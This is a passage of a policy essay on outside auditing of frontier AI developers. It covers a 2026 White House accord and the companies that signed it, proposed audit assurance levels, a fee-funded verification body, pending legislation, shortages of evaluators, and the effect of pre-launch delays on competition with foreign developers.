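The outside auditor checks the company's controls. This could include pre-launch tests, but the accord does not require an outsider to examine each model before release. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord also does not set up a common auditor or a single method. Two companies could both keep their promise even if one hired a specialist in deceptive models and the other hired a general accounting firm.

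The accord does bring in Meta, which has neither signed the EU Code nor been named in the CAISI announcement. The three voluntary arrangements overlap as follows:

| Company | EU Code's safety chapter | CAISI agreement | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
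| Meta | No | None in the May announcement | Yes |

Four close competitors have therefore made all three promises. If rivalry were the only obstacle to outside scrutiny, and each company trusted the others to comply, these four should already be giving evaluators more time. The short testing periods for GPT-6 Astra came before the accord, so they are not evidence of whether it has helped. They do suggest that the Code and the CAISI agreements had not been enough, perhaps because no company can see how much time its competitors allow.

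The accord had no published deadlines until December. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have a board committee review compliance by then, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

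So the auditors are due a month before the standards they will presumably check. Starting early could let them help the companies write better standards, but an auditor who helps write a standard is less independent when judging whether the client meets it. OpenAI's November agreements with outside evaluators may be an early result of the accord, but the company had promised to admit such evaluators before the accord existed.

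The government's new Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, may provide more detail. It is to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That puts the deadline at about the start of February 2027. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law.

### Proposals for stronger audits

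Brundage and colleagues proposed a more demanding kind of audit in January 2026. Auditors would check a developer's safety claims against confidential evidence and judge its practices against outside standards. They would examine the whole company, including internal deployment, protection against theft and how managers make safety decisions.

Because audits vary so much, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. They recommend that all frontier developers start at the lowest level, which they consider the peak of current practice. At this level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach the next level soon, which requires more confidential information and a broader view of the company. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.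 Nobody can yet do that reliably, so Brundage and colleagues recommend research and trials before anyone requires the top two levels.

A label of this kind could make it easier for rivals to see one another's efforts. A customer told only that a company "passed an audit" cannot tell whether the audit involved a week of questions or months of inspection. If every report carried an assurance level, a developer could advertise a deeper audit but could not easily hide that it had chosen the cheapest one. The label would need an expiry condition, because a conclusion may be out of date within weeks. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

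They also want standard contracts, so that a developer cannot shop around for an auditor with easier terms. A new body would supervise the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. Insurers and government buyers could add pressure by requiring audits before they cover or buy a system.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* concentrates on who hires and pays the examiner. An independent verification organisation, in this November 2026 proposal, is a licensed body that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. The process would work roughly like this:

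1. An oversight body decides which organisations qualify and for what kinds of work.
2. Developers pay a compulsory fee into a common fund.
3. A separately governed administrator chooses the evaluator and pays it from the fund.
4. The evaluator writes down its questions, methods and required access before testing begins.
5. If the developer refuses access, a neutral authority decides the dispute.
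6. The evaluator reports its findings, and tests any corrections the developer makes.

The oversight body would also inspect a random sample of completed evaluations. Several of these steps resemble the changes that made pollution audits in Gujarat more truthful. The American proposal does more to secure access, which pollution auditors had less trouble getting. It would let evaluators report that the evidence was insufficient, so a developer could not improve its result by withholding documents.

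The proposal's main cautionary example is the credit rating industry before 2008. Banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked a rating. Drug companies also help pay for reviews of their products, but their fees go to the US Food and Drug Administration, so they cannot choose a more lenient reviewer. If AI developers had to pay into a common fund, what each one paid would not depend on whether it liked the findings.

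Its four researchers also question whether frontier developers should be the main concern. A hospital or employer needs to know how a model works in its own setting, and tests for catastrophic danger will not show that. But spreading the few qualified evaluators across thousands of such uses would leave fewer for pre-launch tests. Some of the researchers belong to organisations that work on AI evaluation, so they could benefit from a wider market for it.

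American lawmakers have begun to consider making outside assessment compulsory. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce. Connecticut is trying an incentive instead. It will approve up to five verification organisations for a pilot, and companies that pass can use the result to support their defence in civil lawsuits. This may attract companies that fear liability, but it also makes a pass more valuable to companies that don't deserve one.

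### Cost and the supply of auditors

A rule that applies equally to all developers can still burden some more than others. A fixed fee or a month of engineers' time is a small expense for Google but a large one for a new company. Lawmakers can limit this difference with thresholds, such as the $500 million in revenue in SB 53, and with fees that rise with a company's size. Any threshold leaves some developers out, and Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to update thresholds as the technology changes. A small developer just below the threshold might still build a dangerous model, and would be able to launch it sooner than rivals covered by the rule.

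Delay also has drawbacks that no fee schedule can remove. A model that finds security flaws, for example, helps defenders only once they can use it. A pre-launch rule could reduce this problem by allowing limited early release to hospitals, banks or other defenders while tests continue. In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans favoured independent safety standards for AI developers even if development slowed down. The poll shows that many people accept the trade-off in principle, but it doesn't show how long a delay would be worthwhile.

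The shortage of qualified examiners is a more immediate problem. Suppose five developers each release six major models a year, and a law gives a biology team 20 working days with each model. That makes 120 weeks of testing, enough to occupy more than two teams all year. Cyber and deception tests would need as many again. If all five companies launched in the same month, the law would require five teams in each speciality at once.

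Until there are more evaluation teams, a strict rule could leave developers waiting for one, and they could often use the EU Code's exception for a lack of qualified evaluators. A developer has to search for an evaluator before using that exception, but a failed search would save it time. A regulator could ask the developer to show which evaluators it approached and what terms it offered, since an evaluator who declined four days of work might have accepted 20.

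A gradual start gives the auditing profession time to grow. Illinois will not require audits until 2028, which leaves more than a year to train people, though auditors will also need agreed methods. If too many firms are licensed too soon, weak auditors could compete by being quick and agreeable. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors under the White House accord. Schellman sells accredited assurance services and could gain from stricter requirements, but both proposals also make supervision of auditors central.

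### Industry influence and rivals abroad

Developers know the most about their models, so lawmakers will need their help to write workable rules, but the companies also have an interest in rules that suit them. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the government could act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. The threshold would be at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the verification proposal. The government would have no power to respond to smaller harms, even if an evaluator found many of them.

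Developers can also influence evaluators less deliberately, because their staff and the evaluators often share ideas about which risks matter. Recruiting evaluators from medicine, accounting and other fields would bring in people with different assumptions, though they would need time to learn how the models work. It would be easier to keep developers off the bodies that choose and pay evaluators, and those bodies could still consult developers.

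The hardest objection is that foreign competitors may not have to follow the same rules. If every American developer had to wait a month before launch, for example, Chinese developers still would not. The EU Act partly avoids this problem because it applies to any developer that sells in the EU, wherever the company is based. It cannot slow a company that sells only elsewhere, or a government that develops AI for its own use.

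The effect of a delay depends on how far the covered companies are ahead of the nearest developer that the rule does not cover. With a six-month lead, a 28-day delay uses up about 15% of it, or less if testing runs alongside other preparations. With no lead, any delay puts the covered companies behind. The 90 days in the withdrawn American draft would have used up about half of a six-month lead. A shorter window with early access to checkpoints would be easier to defend.

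Outside scrutiny can also protect a lead. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would check how well a company guards its models against theft. A foreign rival that steals an American model gains far more than a month, so an audit that finds a security weakness first could be worth the time it takes.
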